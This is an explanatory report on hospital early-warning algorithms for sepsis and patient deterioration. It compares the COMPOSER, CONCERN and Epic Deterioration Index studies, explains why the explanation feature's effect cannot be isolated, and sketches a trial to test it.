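The COMPOSER study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before launch with 1,152 afterwards, at two emergency departments. Deaths in hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.5. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The estimated benefit is larger because a statistical model predicted that the rate would otherwise have risen to 11.4%, given the season, the patients' illnesses and other factors. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall. The study didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such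 as unnecessary antibiotics.

In the 2026 study of Epic Deterioration Index alerts sent to rapid response teams, the risk-adjusted odds of death among high-risk patients fell by 18%. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the teams were called in 37.5% of hospital stays after the programme began, up from 25.3%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

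| System | Comparison | Deaths without it | Deaths with it | Introduced together with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Ward patients, randomised by unit | 0.95% | 0.55% | Display and staff training |
| COMPOSER | Emergency patients with sepsis, before and after | 11.4% (predicted) | 9.5% | Nurse alerts, quick messages to doctors, training and feedback |
| Epic index with automatic notifications | High-risk patients in 11 hospitals, before and after | 23.1% | 18.6% | Staff education, alerts in the record and messages to response teams |

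The death rates differ so much because the studies had different patients, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. Each study also tested a whole programme rather than an algorithm alone. One of the senior researchers told Rutgers Health that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm." A 2026 review of randomised trials, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, likewise describes surveillance as a series of steps from collecting data to treating the patient, and notes that its effect may depend on every step.

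None of these results can be credited to the explanation, because no group of nurses received the same alerts without it. COMPOSER's alert showed the model's top reasons, and Kwong and colleagues call this an essential step towards meeting clinicians' need for explanations. The method behind the list was basic. It multiplied each input by the model's sensitivity to that input at the patient's current values, whereas Integrated Gradients averages the sensitivity along a path from a reference patient. Patients may have done better whether or not the list was accurate.

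A trial that compared alerts with and without a list of reasons could measure how many patients who go on to deteriorate get a bedside check within an hour, and how many of the others get treatment they don't need. This would show whether the list changes what staff do. Deaths would be a poor measure because the trial would take much longer. To detect a fall in the death rate from 9.5% to 9.0%, researchers would need about 53,000 patients with sepsis in each group, and COMPOSER's two departments would take about 36 years to see that many.
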